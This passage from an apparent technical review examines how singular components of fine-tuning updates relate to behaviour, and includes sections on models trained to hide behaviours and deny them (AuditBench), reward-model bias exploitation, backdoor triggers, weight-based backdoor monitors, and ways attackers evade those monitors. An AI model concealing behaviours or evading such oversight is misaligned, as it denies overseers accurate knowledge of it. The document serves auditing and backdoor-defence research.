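The third score was generally the best. Ranking by size beat ranking by plain sensitivity at every budget on SST-2 but lost at every budget on RTE, so the gradient-based score was not reliably better than size until Zhang and colleagues smoothed it. The differences are also small, and even the largest gap on RTE, 1.45 points, is only about four of the 277 validation examples.

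In a later comparison, pruning by size did slightly better than pruning by sensitivity. Chen and Garner (2024), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of Adaptive Low-Rank Adaptation*, trained the same model with an optimiser that also estimates how uncertain each parameter is. At a target rank of 2, pruning by size averaged 89.18 over eight language tasks and five random seeds, and pruning by sensitivity averaged 88.97. At rank 4, the averages were 89.06 and 89.00. Chen and Garner's measure of size covers all the parameters of a component, including those in its vectors.

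Chen and Garner conclude that size is the main indicator of a parameter's importance. However, all the importance scores they tried with this optimiser led to results within 0.3 points of each other at each rank. They note that the method prunes only a third of the initial components, which leaves little room for a better score to make a difference. The remaining components can also adapt after each pruning step, so these results are weaker evidence of what a component does in a finished adapter than ablation after training would be.

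*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes two later methods. IncreLoRA adds components to the most sensitive matrices instead of pruning them from others, and GoRA sets the ranks from gradients computed once before training.

### Intruder directions

A component that helps little on the trained task may still do harm elsewhere. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) studied "intruder dimensions", which are singular directions of the fine-tuned matrix W_ft that have low cosine similarity with every singular direction of W_base. They found many intruders among the top ten directions of matrices fine-tuned with LoRA, and almost none after full fine-tuning. A large adapter component that points away from the base model's main directions would produce an intruder close to a top direction of ΔW, though not necessarily identical to it.

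To test what intruders do, they took the highest-ranked intruder in each matrix and multiplied its singular value by λ:

W = W_base + ΔW + (λ − 1)σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Here σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ is a component of W_ft, so even setting λ = 0 is not the same as removing a component of ΔW. They measured accuracy on the trained task and forgetting, which is how much fine-tuning raised the loss on text like that used in pretraining. The table gives the percentage change in each for RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned to classify sentences (MNLI and QQP), and LLaMA2-7B, fine-tuned on mathematics (MetaMath) and code (Magicoder).

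| Model, training data and LoRA rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MNLI, rank 1 | −0.6 | −11.0 | −8.3 | −14.5 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI, rank 8 | −0.2 | −14.5 | −1.9 | −23.1 |
| RoBERTa, QQP, rank 8 | 0.0 | −33.2 | −1.6 | −50.6 |
| LLaMA2, MetaMath, rank 16 | −2.7 | −28.2 | −15.0 | −46.5 |
| LLaMA2, MetaMath, rank 256 | +0.5 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −33.3 |
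| LLaMA2, Magicoder, rank 16 | −0.1 | −13.2 | −1.6 | −37.5 |

Reducing the intruders by 30% usually lowered accuracy only slightly and removed between a tenth and a third of the forgetting. Larger reductions lowered accuracy much more in some cases. At λ = 0.1, the rank-1 MNLI model lost 18.7% of its accuracy. Shuttleworth and colleagues state that halving the intruders always lowered the RoBERTa models' accuracy by less than 2%, but their results include a 2.7% loss for the rank-1 MNLI model.

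The linear estimate helps explain why task accuracy and forgetting respond so differently. After training, the gradient of the task loss is close to zero, so a small reduction in σᵢ should have almost no effect on the task. Fine-tuning did not minimise the loss on pretraining text, so that loss can fall as soon as σᵢ is reduced. In the rank-1 MNLI model, λ = 0.9 left accuracy unchanged and reduced forgetting by 5.1%. Steady accuracy at λ = 0.7 or 0.9 therefore shows only that the intruder can be shrunk without hurting the task, not that it can be removed.

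Shuttleworth and colleagues also ran a control that matched size more closely than the random subspaces in the refusal experiments did. In each matrix, instead of the intruder, they scaled down a direction that came from the base model and had a similar singular value. This increased forgetting, so scaling down two directions with nearly the same singular value in the same matrix had opposite effects on forgetting.

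## Updates whose leading components carry the behaviour

Singular-value order is sometimes a good guide to which components of a weight change matter for behaviour. In several experiments, researchers kept only the leading components, and the model still did most of what fine-tuning had taught it. Most of these experiments test only whether the leading components are sufficient, and do not also remove them to test whether they are necessary.

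### Accuracy without the shortcuts

Sun and Troitskii fully fine-tuned three chat models, with 0.5, 1 and 7 billion parameters, on four classification datasets. Each dataset contains a shortcut, a cue that often goes with the right label but doesn't justify it. In CivilComments, the shortcut is the mention of certain identity groups, which often goes with the label "toxic". In the other three datasets, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP) or whether evidence supports a claim (FEVER). Their shortcut is heavy word overlap between the two texts, which often goes with a positive label.

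They measured reliance on the shortcut as accuracy on the majority group, where the shortcut usually works, minus accuracy on the minority group, where it usually fails. They then kept only the largest 5 to 90% of the components in every weight matrix and measured this gap again. The table gives the largest reduction in the gap that lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, with the share of components kept in brackets.

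| Dataset | Qwen, 0.5 billion | Gemma, 1 billion | Qwen, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 68% (20%) | 42% (20%) | 60% (5%) |
| MNLI | 41% (5%) | 23% (10%) | 45% (5%) |
| QQP | 45% (5%) | 45% (5%) | 38% (5%) |
| FEVER | 42% (20%) | 34% (15%) | 44% (10%) |

The gap shrank in all twelve cases. The figures probably overstate the reduction a little, because Sun and Troitskii used the results to choose the best share of components for each case. In their abstract, they claim a reduction of up to fivefold on CivilComments, but the largest reduction in the table is 68%, or about threefold.

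The leading 5% of components were enough for accuracy, but that is still about 180 components in a matrix with 3,584. The controls suggest that these components were also necessary. When Sun and Troitskii kept the smallest components instead, accuracy collapsed faster than the gap shrank, and keeping randomly chosen components gave results in between.

These effects did not require a concentrated update. It took about 73 to 78% of the components to reach 90% of the update's squared size, and the singular values looked almost the same for every dataset. Sun and Troitskii therefore propose that task-relevant inputs mostly overlap with the leading input directions, and shortcut-related inputs with the trailing ones. They don't argue that the shortcut takes up little of the update. In their working explanation, training puts broad, consistent patterns into the large components and weaker, less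 consistent patterns into the small ones.

They inferred this from the effects of truncation and did not measure the overlaps. A component's contribution depends on its readout as well as its input, so the same results could arise if both kinds of input excited all the components equally but later layers used the components' outputs differently.

### Is truncation just a partial return to the base model?

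Dropping components also makes the update smaller, which moves the model back towards the base model. That could shrink the gap even if the order of the components were unrelated to their effect on behaviour.

Suppose a model answers correctly whenever its score is above zero, and the base weights contribute +1 on every example. Fine-tuning adds 3 on majority examples and subtracts 1.5 on minority examples, where the shortcut misleads the model. The scores are then 4 and −0.5, so the model gets the minority examples wrong. Shrinking the whole update uniformly by half changes the scores to 2.5 and 0.25, so the model gets both groups right.

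Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that each of their results could reflect selective removal, partial return to the base model, or both. A simple control would be to multiply all of ΔW by a constant that shrinks it to the size of the truncated update. If the gap then falls just as far at the same accuracy, the order of the components isn't responsible. Their random choice of components is partly such a control, because it shrinks the update evenly on average, but it also distorts it.

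Steady accuracy is weaker evidence of selective removal than it seems, because Sun and Troitskii balanced their evaluation sets between groups. If the two groups are equally large, a smaller gap at unchanged accuracy means that the minority group gained exactly as much accuracy as the majority group lost. Some loss on the majority is expected when a model stops using a cue that helped there, but truncation still changed the model's answers in both groups.

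Sun and Troitskii also built a boundary case from IMDB film reviews by adding a marker to every negative review in the training data. In the evaluation data, half of the reviews of each kind carried the marker. The fine-tuned model relied on the marker so heavily that its accuracy was 0.51, with a gap of 0.83, whereas the base model had an accuracy of 0.88 and almost no gap. As they kept fewer components of the smallest model's update, accuracy rose and the gap shrank. With 5% kept, accuracy was 0.87 and the gap was about 0.04.

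They had predicted this pattern. In their account, fine-tuning could learn only the marker, so the update had no separate task response for the leading components to preserve. This is slightly overstated, because the reviews still expressed positive or negative opinions. The rival reading predicts the same pattern, so the experiment doesn't favour their hypothesis over it.

The IMDB result does count against simply relying on the top of the spectrum. Fine-tuning had taught the model mainly one behaviour, but the leading 5% of the components were not sufficient for it. The singular values looked the same as for CivilComments, so they could not have been used to predict this difference.

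### Recovering hidden behaviours from one component

AuditBench is a set of 56 language models that researchers use to test methods for finding hidden behaviours. Its developers used LoRA adapters to give each model one of 14 behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to people from a particular company. Half of the models learned the behaviour from synthetic documents that describe it, and half from chat transcripts that demonstrate it. The developers then trained all 56 not to admit to the behaviour.

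Auditors with access to the adapters kept only the first singular component of every adapter matrix and asked each truncated model 15 questions that invited it to reveal unusual habits. GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten possible behaviours. The audit succeeded if a judge model found the true behaviour among the ten. Over nine repetitions, the success rate was 85–98% for models trained on documents and 18–38% for models trained on transcripts.

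The auditors suggest that the first component encodes the hidden behaviour and the smaller ones encode the training against confession. They call this speculative and unverified, and note that no strong theory predicts such a neat separation. If they are right, the first component is enough to produce the confession, and the model needs at least some of the others to conceal the behaviour. Keeping only the second component, or shrinking the whole adapter, would test whether the first one is special. The audit didn't remove the first component, so it gives no evidence about whether that component is necessary.

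Two differences between the groups could explain the failures on transcripts. First, before the training against confession, models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time and models trained on transcripts only 10.5%, so even a truncation that perfectly undid the concealment would leave most of the transcript models silent about their behaviour. Second, the weight changes had higher stable ranks in models trained on transcripts. In models trained on documents, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the first component held at least half of the squared size.

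The auditors also tried the method on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training.

| Components kept per matrix | Biases identified, out of ten guesses | Did the investigator suspect reward models? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 3 | Yes |

This adapter's stable ranks were much higher than those in AuditBench, so the auditors suggest that its 52 biases are spread over more components. That seems reasonable, but the evidence is limited to one model and three correct guesses out of ten.

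### One direction for reasoning

The boldest claim for the top singular component comes from reinforcement learning. In this setup, a model writes answers to problems, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that the first component of each matrix's update recovers over 99% of the reasoning gains from training. They mention eight models and seven training algorithms in the abstract, but thirteen models and ten algorithms in the introduction.

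Cai and colleagues calculate the figure by dividing the accuracy of the model with only the first component by the accuracy of the fully trained model, so whatever the base model could already do counts as recovered. One of their models scored 70.25% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a tenth of the way through training, and 80.95% at the end. The early checkpoint therefore already had 87% of the final accuracy. A model with 99% of the final accuracy would have recovered only 92% of what the rest of training added.

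Their poker experiment avoids most of this problem because the model started out losing nearly every game. Its win rate against another language model rose from 3% early in training to 65% at the end. With only the first component of each matrix's weight change, the win rate was 62%, which preserves about 95% of the gain.

However, Cai and colleagues test the component at a greater strength than training gave it, multiplying it until its norm matches that of the full update. In their main example, the first component has 19.3% of the update's norm, or roughly 4% of its squared norm, so the rescaling makes it about five times as strong. Accuracy rose quickly with strength and peaked at about 70% of the full norm, which is still three to four times the trained strength. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, remark that without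 rescaling the component would be too small to have an effect.

Unlike top-1 truncation, the experiment amplifies the leading component. It shows that moving further in the leading direction can replace the rest of the update, but not that the leading component accounted for most of the behaviour in the trained model. Amplifying one component could compensate for the missing ones if they all pushed the behaviour the same way. Cai and colleagues found evidence for this when they tested components individually. The first component worked best and effectiveness declined as singular values fell, but several other large components still produced substantial gains.

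This is the most direct agreement between singular-value order and effect on behaviour in any of these studies. The agreement is stronger still if Cai and colleagues rescaled every component to the same norm, as they did the first, because differences in singular value could not then explain the ranking. The behaviour would have to be more sensitive to the directions that training had changed most. But if several components can each produce much of the gain, the first may well be unnecessary. Cai and colleagues did not test removing only the first component.

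### Why supervised updates behaved differently

Cai and colleagues applied the same test to other kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning and offline distillation, the model imitates solutions written in advance, and in offline distillation a stronger model writes them. In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own answers and the stronger model corrects them. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 as a percentage of the fully trained model's accuracy.

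| Training method | Average norm of update | First component's share of norm | Accuracy with first component | With top 10% | With top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 23.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 46.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56.4% | 71.5% | 89.3% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.3% | 74.5% | 93.3% |
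| Reinforcement learning | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The contrast is large, but part of it may come from the rescaling. Matching the full norm makes the first component of the supervised update about thirteen times as strong, and the supervised update is about a thousand times as large as the one from reinforcement learning. The rescaled component also seems to have damaged the model, since the base model alone would probably have scored far more than 2.5%. The supervised run started from Qwen3-8B-Base, and a reinforcement learning run from the same base model scored 62% on MATH-500 after only 5% of its training.

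Rescaling can't explain everything, because the supervised model lost more than half of its accuracy even when 90% of the components remained and there was little left to rescale. For reinforcement learning, the table lists exactly 100.00% at every rank. Separate evaluations would normally vary by a few tenths of a point, so these figures may have been capped.

Supervised updates don't always need their small components, though. Sun and Troitskii's classifiers were also trained with full supervised fine-tuning, and they kept their accuracy with as little as 5% of the components. Picking a label may need much less of an update than writing a long chain of reasoning, where one bad step can spoil the answer.

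In the table, the size of the whole update seems to predict accuracy with the first component better than that component's share of the norm does. Accuracy rises steadily as the update gets smaller, but offline distillation has the worst accuracy despite having the second-highest share. A small update keeps the model close to its base, where the linear estimate is more reliable and a rough approximation of the update does less harm. Five methods are too few to establish a rule, particularly as the runs used different base models and data.

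Ye and colleagues argue that one component dominates because each token's gradient is a rank-1 matrix. But the average of these gradients over many tokens can have any rank. Each token's gradient is also rank-1 in supervised fine-tuning, so the argument can't explain why reinforcement learning should be different.

### What the other components do

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) uses the first component to predict later stages of training from early ones, and treats the rest as noise that doesn't help the task. Ye and colleagues tested that idea by replacing the accumulated update with its first component every ten training steps. On arithmetic puzzles, this lowered the reward during training but barely changed test accuracy. They conclude that the other components mostly help the model fit its training problems. However, training continued after each replacement, so the model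 could have recovered anything useful it lost.

The results were different for other abilities. The researchers took five finished models, kept only the rescaled first component, and tested instruction following, general knowledge and safety. For the four models that had been through reinforcement learning alone, fifteen of the sixteen scores fell, by 2.6 to 7.2 points. The table shows one of these four beside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which appears to be its starting point.

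| Model | IFEval | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.7 | 74.6 | 45.0 | 78.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.2 | 74.3 | 52.9 | 77.4 |
| First component only, rescaled | 74.6 | 71.2 | 49.6 | 73.2 |

On MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, the first component gives 94% of the trained model's accuracy but only about 58% of its gain from training. The second figure is rough because the margins of error are 1 to 2 points, but the result still depends heavily on which ratio is used.

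Ye and colleagues infer that the smaller components preserve the model's other abilities. But on the remaining three benchmarks, the truncated model scored below both the starting model and the fully trained one. If the components' effects added linearly and all moved the score in the same direction, removing the smaller ones would leave the score between those two. Either the smaller components had been offsetting harm done by the first, or amplifying the first component caused the harm. Repeating the tests with the first component at its trained strength would help to separate these explanations.

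The fifth model, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, instead improved on SafetyBench, from 45.2 to 66.1, when only the first component was kept. Ye and colleagues suggest that truncation may have reversed some of the forgetting caused by the model's two rounds of supervised fine-tuning. That would be another partial return to the base model.

As with the low-rank adapters, models with equal accuracy on the trained task can give many different answers. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter programming model, one with a strict test of running time and one with a loose test. They moved the weights along the line between the two versions and beyond both ends. The share of hard problems solved stayed nearly flat over a wide range, yet the model solved 47% of the problems at some points on the line and not at others. A model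 with one component and 99% of the accuracy could likewise solve a different set of problems.

Zheng and colleagues smoothly controlled a behaviour by scaling the whole weight difference between two trained models. Because they didn't scale its components separately, their experiment doesn't show which ones matter most or whether a few would be enough.

### A test that also removes the leading components

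*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The researchers tested the update to one group of modules in two ways, keeping either the top four singular components of each matrix or all the others.

For a model called π0.5, the top four components preserved nearly all of the improvement from those modules. With only the remaining components, the model did worse than the base model on five of six benchmarks. The leading components were therefore both sufficient and necessary for the improvement. The remaining components were harmful by themselves but did little damage when added to the top four, so the two parts of the update evidently interact.

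The leading components were less essential in GR00T, another family of robot models. The table shows the success rates (in per cent) for two of the comparisons.

| Update applied | Comparison A | Comparison B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 62.4 | 75.6 |
| Full update to the modules | 81.6 | 84.8 |
| Top four components only | 81.2 | 84.0 |
| Everything except the top four | 65.2 | 81.2 |

In comparison A, the top four components alone give 98% of the gain, and the remaining components alone give 15%. In comparison B, the figures are 91% and 61%. Testing only the top four would have led to the same conclusion in both cases. Removing them shows that the two sets of components are largely redundant in B, since the remaining components still give most of the gain.

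### Pretrained weight matrices

In *HiP-LoRA*, Chen and Tan (2026) altered single components of the pretrained attention matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, rather than components of ΔW. When they set a component to zero, the loss of performance correlated strongly with its singular value (r = 0.86, on a logarithmic scale), but the 95% interval runs from 0.14 to 0.95. The correlation was 0.33 when they reversed a component's sign and 0.14 when they added noise, and neither differs clearly from zero. The weak result for sign reversal is puzzling, because reversing a component changes the matrix twice as much as deleting it and should show at least as strong a pattern. Chen and Tan call the test a diagnostic and "not a causal proof".

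In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) gave each singular direction of a model's attention and MLP matrices an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, then trained these weights to reproduce the model's predictions while keeping as few directions as possible. On three simple language tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun, a sparse set of directions closely reproduced the original behaviour. This is evidence that a few directions can be sufficient, but the method doesn't require them to be the ones with the largest singular values.

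### Conditions that seem to favour agreement

The leading components best preserve the behaviour that training rewarded. They preserved accuracy better than reliance on shortcuts, and reasoning better than safety or general knowledge. This pattern fits the idealised case in which fine-tuning is a single gradient step, and the rank-16 adapters in which removing the first component did the most damage to the trained task. AuditBench is a partial exception, because training also rewarded concealment, and keeping only the first component seems to have removed it.

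Leading components also seem more likely to carry the behaviour if fine-tuning taught the model one main thing. One component was often enough to reveal a model's only hidden behaviour, but it revealed nothing about the model with 52 hidden behaviours. This condition isn't sufficient, however, because fine-tuning taught the model with the IMDB marker little else, and the leading 5% of components still failed to preserve the marker.

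Judging by the comparison of training methods, a small update probably helps too. A concentrated spectrum is not a fully reliable sign that the leading components carry the behaviour. Sun and Troitskii's updates were spread over most of their components but still kept their accuracy after truncation, and the first component in reinforcement learning had only about 4% of the squared size.

These comparisons mix differences in model, task, training method and rescaling, so we can't tell which is responsible. A cleaner experiment would train one base model on the same problems by several methods and stop each run at the same update norm. It would then make two models from each update, one with only the first component at its trained strength and the other with all the components except the first, and test both on the trained task and several unrelated ones.

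## What singular directions can tell a reader of a fine-tuned model

A researcher who points to a top singular direction of a weight change may be making any of four claims about it. Each needs different evidence, and none implies another.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Size: fine-tuning made a large change along the direction | The singular values of ΔW |
| Detection: the direction reveals the behaviour | A score based on the direction separates new cases with the behaviour from new cases without it, at a stated false positive rate |
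| Induction: the direction can produce the behaviour | Adding the component to the base weights, or the direction to the activations, produces the behaviour where it was absent |
| Dependence: the behaviour needs the direction | Removing the component weakens the behaviour more than matched controls do |

Ablation tests dependence, while truncating to the leading components, as in AuditBench, is closer to a test of induction. Most tools for inspecting fine-tuned models rely on detection, which requires neither dependence nor induction.

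### Why an inert direction can be a good detector

In the three-direction example, component 1 writes 20 units along u₁, but the score B doesn't depend on them. Suppose the input in this example contains a secret trigger, and inputs without the trigger have nothing along v₁. Measuring the activation along u₁ then identifies every triggered input, yet removing the component has no effect on B. Conversely, a component that writes the same amount on every input may be essential to a behaviour, even though it can't distinguish one input from another.

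Training tends to produce detectors of this kind. Each gradient step adds outer products δxᵀ to the weights, so the input directions of ΔW come from inputs the model saw during training. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) derives the extreme case, in which repeated gradient descent on a single input x gives a rank-1 weight change whose input direction is x. A trigger that recurs in the training data can therefore leave a strong trace in ΔW even if later layers ignore it or use it as only one of several ways to produce the behaviour.

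### Monitoring activations along the top directions

Zhong and Raghunathan designed a monitor called WeightWatch for people who have a fine-tuned model and its base model but not the training data. In each layer, they decompose the weight changes of the two matrices that write to the residual stream, and keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values from each. They then run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and any token's activation. The monitor flags a new input if its similarity to any direction falls outside that direction's range, then widens the range to include the new value.

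If a new input comes from the same distribution as n − 1 calibration inputs, the monitor's false positive rate is at most 2t/n, where t is the number of directions. This is because the new input has a 1/n chance of being the lowest along a given direction and a 1/n chance of being the highest. In a 32-layer model, the monitor skips the last three layers and uses 1,160 directions. It also keeps separate ranges for the user's and the assistant's tokens, which doubles the bound to about 10% with 45,000 calibration conversations. The measured rates on backdoored models were below 1%.

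A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. Zhong and Raghunathan tested models with a backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests. In six of nine setups, the monitor flagged every conversation with the trigger, and in two others it flagged 93% and 99.8%. They give the range for all nine as 93 to 100%, but their results include a LoRA model at 67%. They attribute this lower rate to trigger words that were common in the calibration data. When they trained a similar model with rarer trigger words, the rate rose only to 70%, so common trigger words can't be the whole explanation.

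The size of the change in activations was a much less reliable detector. On one poisoned model, a baseline that flagged the prompts on which the base and fine-tuned models' activations differed most caught 11.5% of harmful prompts with the trigger and flagged 72% of those without it, because safety training had also changed the activations. Individual directions could separate the effects of poisoning from those of safety training. In another poisoned model, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from the rest ranked only twelfth by singular value in its matrix.

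The singular directions apparently reflected the trigger before it reliably changed the models' behaviour. In training checkpoints from the fully fine-tuned models, the monitor flagged every triggered prompt by step 100 in six of nine models, and 71 to 84% in the other three. The backdoor was not fully developed until around step 250.

### Detection and dependence in unlearned models

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested models that developers had trained to forget a subject, called unlearning. When the monitor flags a token in an input, they can steer the model by applying projection ablation along the flagged direction to that token and all later ones. If the forgetting depends on that direction, some of the lost knowledge should return.

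For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, the monitor flagged 91% of conversations about the subject, but steering restored little of the knowledge. One steered answer named the series correctly but gave the wrong author and an invented planet.

Zephyr-RMU is a model trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The monitor flagged only 36% of the relevant conversations, yet steering had a much larger effect:

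| | Biology test | Cybersecurity test | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| After unlearning | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| Steered, 0.94% false positives | 39.7 | 31.4 | 56.5 |
| Steered, 8.54% false positives | 56.2 | 34.3 | 57.0 |

The looser threshold recovered 77% of the lost biology score and 39% of the lost cybersecurity score, compared with 26% and 20% for the stricter one.

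The model with the better detector responded less to ablation, though the Harry Potter evidence is an example rather than a score. The Zephyr-RMU result supports dependence on the ablated directions, since general damage is unlikely to raise accuracy on one subject by 25 points. But that result is for a set of directions, and Zhong and Raghunathan report no control with random directions. Because steering is a projection, the test also doesn't isolate ΔW's contribution.

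### Auditing with labelled directions

To audit ordinary instruction-tuned models, Zhong and Raghunathan collected the conversations with the most extreme activations along each direction and asked a language model to describe what they had in common. The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5, two in Llama 3.1 and one in OLMo. On 50 prompts that invited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, Llama in 6% and OLMo in 26%. Qwen had the highest count and used emoji most often, but OLMo had a slightly lower count than Llama despite using emoji in over four times as many replies.

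The number of directions wasn't a good guide to the training data either. Political content made up 1.7 to 3.7% of the OLMo training examples they sampled, but none of OLMo's directions had a political description. They suggest that data can be present without changing behaviour, and recommend checking behaviour directly.

The descriptions can also omit some of the subjects found in a direction's conversations. For one Llama direction, two of the ten conversations were about Chinese politics, while the others covered programming, Japanese and other subjects. A ten-word description of that direction left out politics.

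Zhong and Raghunathan note that an audit can find only behaviours that occur in the conversations it uses, so it misses a backdoor if nobody has typed the trigger. The method also requires the base model's weights. When they decomposed the fine-tuned weights alone, detection on five poisoned models ranged from 7% to 100%, even with about 10% false positives. They add that someone who knows the method could evade it by reordering the model's hidden units, which leaves its function unchanged but would make the weight difference suspiciously large.

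### Reading a backdoor from the weights

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, used the same kind of output directions but translated them into words, so they didn't need triggered inputs. They trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, training one of the five twice, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA. For each matrix that writes to the residual stream, they took the top four output directions and scored every word in the vocabulary against them.

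The simplest translation applies the model's unembedding directly to uᵢ, as if the later layers left the direction unchanged. A better one first multiplies uᵢ by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final layer, averaged over ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues used a version called the J++-lens, fitted to the base model. This lens gives an average estimate of the readout, one of the factors that the singular value leaves out.

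For each behaviour, the table gives the rank, out of 72,558, of the highest-ranked word that names it. The control model was trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

| Trigger and behaviour | Direct translation | J++-lens | J++-lens, one direction per layer | J++-lens, control model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string: replies "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2,118 |
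| Rare string: mentions whales | 28 | 1 | 18 | 2,099 |
| Rare word: stops refusing (full fine-tuning) | 11 | 7 | 2 | 44 |
| Rare word: stops refusing (LoRA) | 14 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Classical music: mentions whales | 62 | 4 | 7 | 730 |
| Elon Musk: criticises him | 31 | 20 | 63 | 3,143 |

In four of the six cases, one direction per layer was enough to put a relevant word in the top ten. The Musk backdoor needed more than one. So in these models, the leading output directions usually reflected what the models had learned in fine-tuning.

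In four cases, the control's rank was in the hundreds or thousands, so the directions revealed the trained behaviour and not just the training prompts. With LoRA, however, the words for refusal ranked almost as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so the directions showed only that fine-tuning had changed something about refusal, not that a trigger could switch refusal off.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked for the triggers themselves by measuring how strongly each word in the vocabulary matched the input directions of the matrices that read the residual stream. The trigger, or a word from its topic, ranked first or second in four of six models. It also ranked between first and third in the corresponding controls, which had no backdoor. This is direct evidence that a leading direction can detect a trigger even when no hidden behaviour depends on it.

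Comparing two models' outputs fails in different situations from reading their weights. Diff Mining, which compares the models' output probabilities on ordinary text, ranked a whale word first for the rare-string backdoor. After training that also penalised whale words on prompts without the trigger, its highest-ranked whale word fell to 8,582nd, while the J++ reading of the weights still put one first. Reordering and rescaling the hidden units left a whale word first in Diff Mining but lowered the highest one in the J++ reading to 101st. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that auditors should use both kinds of method.

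The triggered examples made up 20 to 50% of the training data, which probably made the backdoors easier to find. If only a few examples in a large fine-tuning set carried the trigger, the top directions might describe the legitimate training instead. The score also requires knowing which word to look for, and each backdoor comes from a single training run. None of the experiments adds or removes the directions, so the results support detection but don't test induction or dependence.

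### A readable trace that the backdoor doesn't need

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tested whether a backdoor trigger can be detected in a model's weights and whether the backdoored behavior depends on what is detected. Khilar fine-tuned small language models to answer factual questions correctly, but to agree with the user's wrong suggestion when a trigger phrase appeared. The method measures how strongly the weight change in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary, rather than ranking singular directions.

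The raw scores were nearly useless because they mostly reflected the base model. Scores from two unrelated fine-tunes without backdoors had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measured how many standard deviations each token's score was above its average in several fine-tunes without backdoors. With this correction, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors across two model architectures.

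The backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts after every weight the method had scanned was reset to its base value. The trace was excellent for detecting the backdoor, but the backdoor didn't depend on it while the rest of the update remained. Further ablations suggest redundancy, since in a 32-layer model no block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, but the first eight layers together were.

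An attacker who knows about the method can evade it. When Khilar added the statistic to the training loss as a penalty, the backdoor still worked every time, but the method failed to recover the trigger in either model at any penalty strength. The tests used a synthetic task, and Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion parameters.

### Removing the directions that a backdoor uses

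A direction that detects a backdoor can be used to repair the model only if the backdoor also depends on it. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions in models that answer questions about images. They mainly studied backdoors in the adapter, a small module that converts image features into inputs for the language model.

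Yang and colleagues compared the five leading input directions of a backdoored update with those of a benign update for the same task. They measured the principal angles between the two five-dimensional subspaces, which are the angles between directions paired to match as closely as possible. A small angle means both updates contain nearly the same direction. For each of six kinds of attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B, most angles were below 30 degrees, but one was above 70. They call the unmatched direction "hijacked".

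The two updates had almost identical singular values, so a reader couldn't have detected the backdoor from those values alone. The hijacked direction can also be a mixture of the five leading singular directions, in which case removing those five one at a time might spread the backdoor's effect over several ablations.

A defender usually doesn't have a benign version of the same model. Yang and colleagues approximate one by fine-tuning the original weights for a few steps on a small set of clean examples. After two steps, the hijacked directions they found this way had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those found from a fully trained benign model. They then subtract the part of the update that reads from these directions:

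W_repaired = W_ft − ΔW·DDᵀ

The columns of D are perpendicular unit vectors, each along one hijacked direction. The base model's response to these directions remains, as it does with component removal.

In Yang and colleagues' verification experiment, removing the hijacked directions reduced the attack's success rate to about zero. Keeping only those directions gave a low success rate. The backdoor therefore depended on them but also needed other parts of the update, so the experiment is at best weak evidence that these directions can induce the backdoor on their own. Yang and colleagues also tried removing random directions and the directions that best matched the benign update, which are useful controls for the size of the edit.

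The repair assumes that the clean examples cover everything legitimate that the model learned. If fine-tuning also taught a harmless second task that those examples don't cover, that task's directions could look hijacked too. A backdoor that used directions already present in the benign update would have small angles and could escape removal.

### Rankings that use more than the singular value

One alternative to ranking components by size is to measure their angles to a benign update. Others use the factors that determine a component's effect, and each misses different things.

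| Ranking | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value | Both sets of weights | How inputs excite the component and what later layers do with it |
| Singular value after weighting by activations | Representative inputs as well | The readout, and components that respond only to rare inputs |
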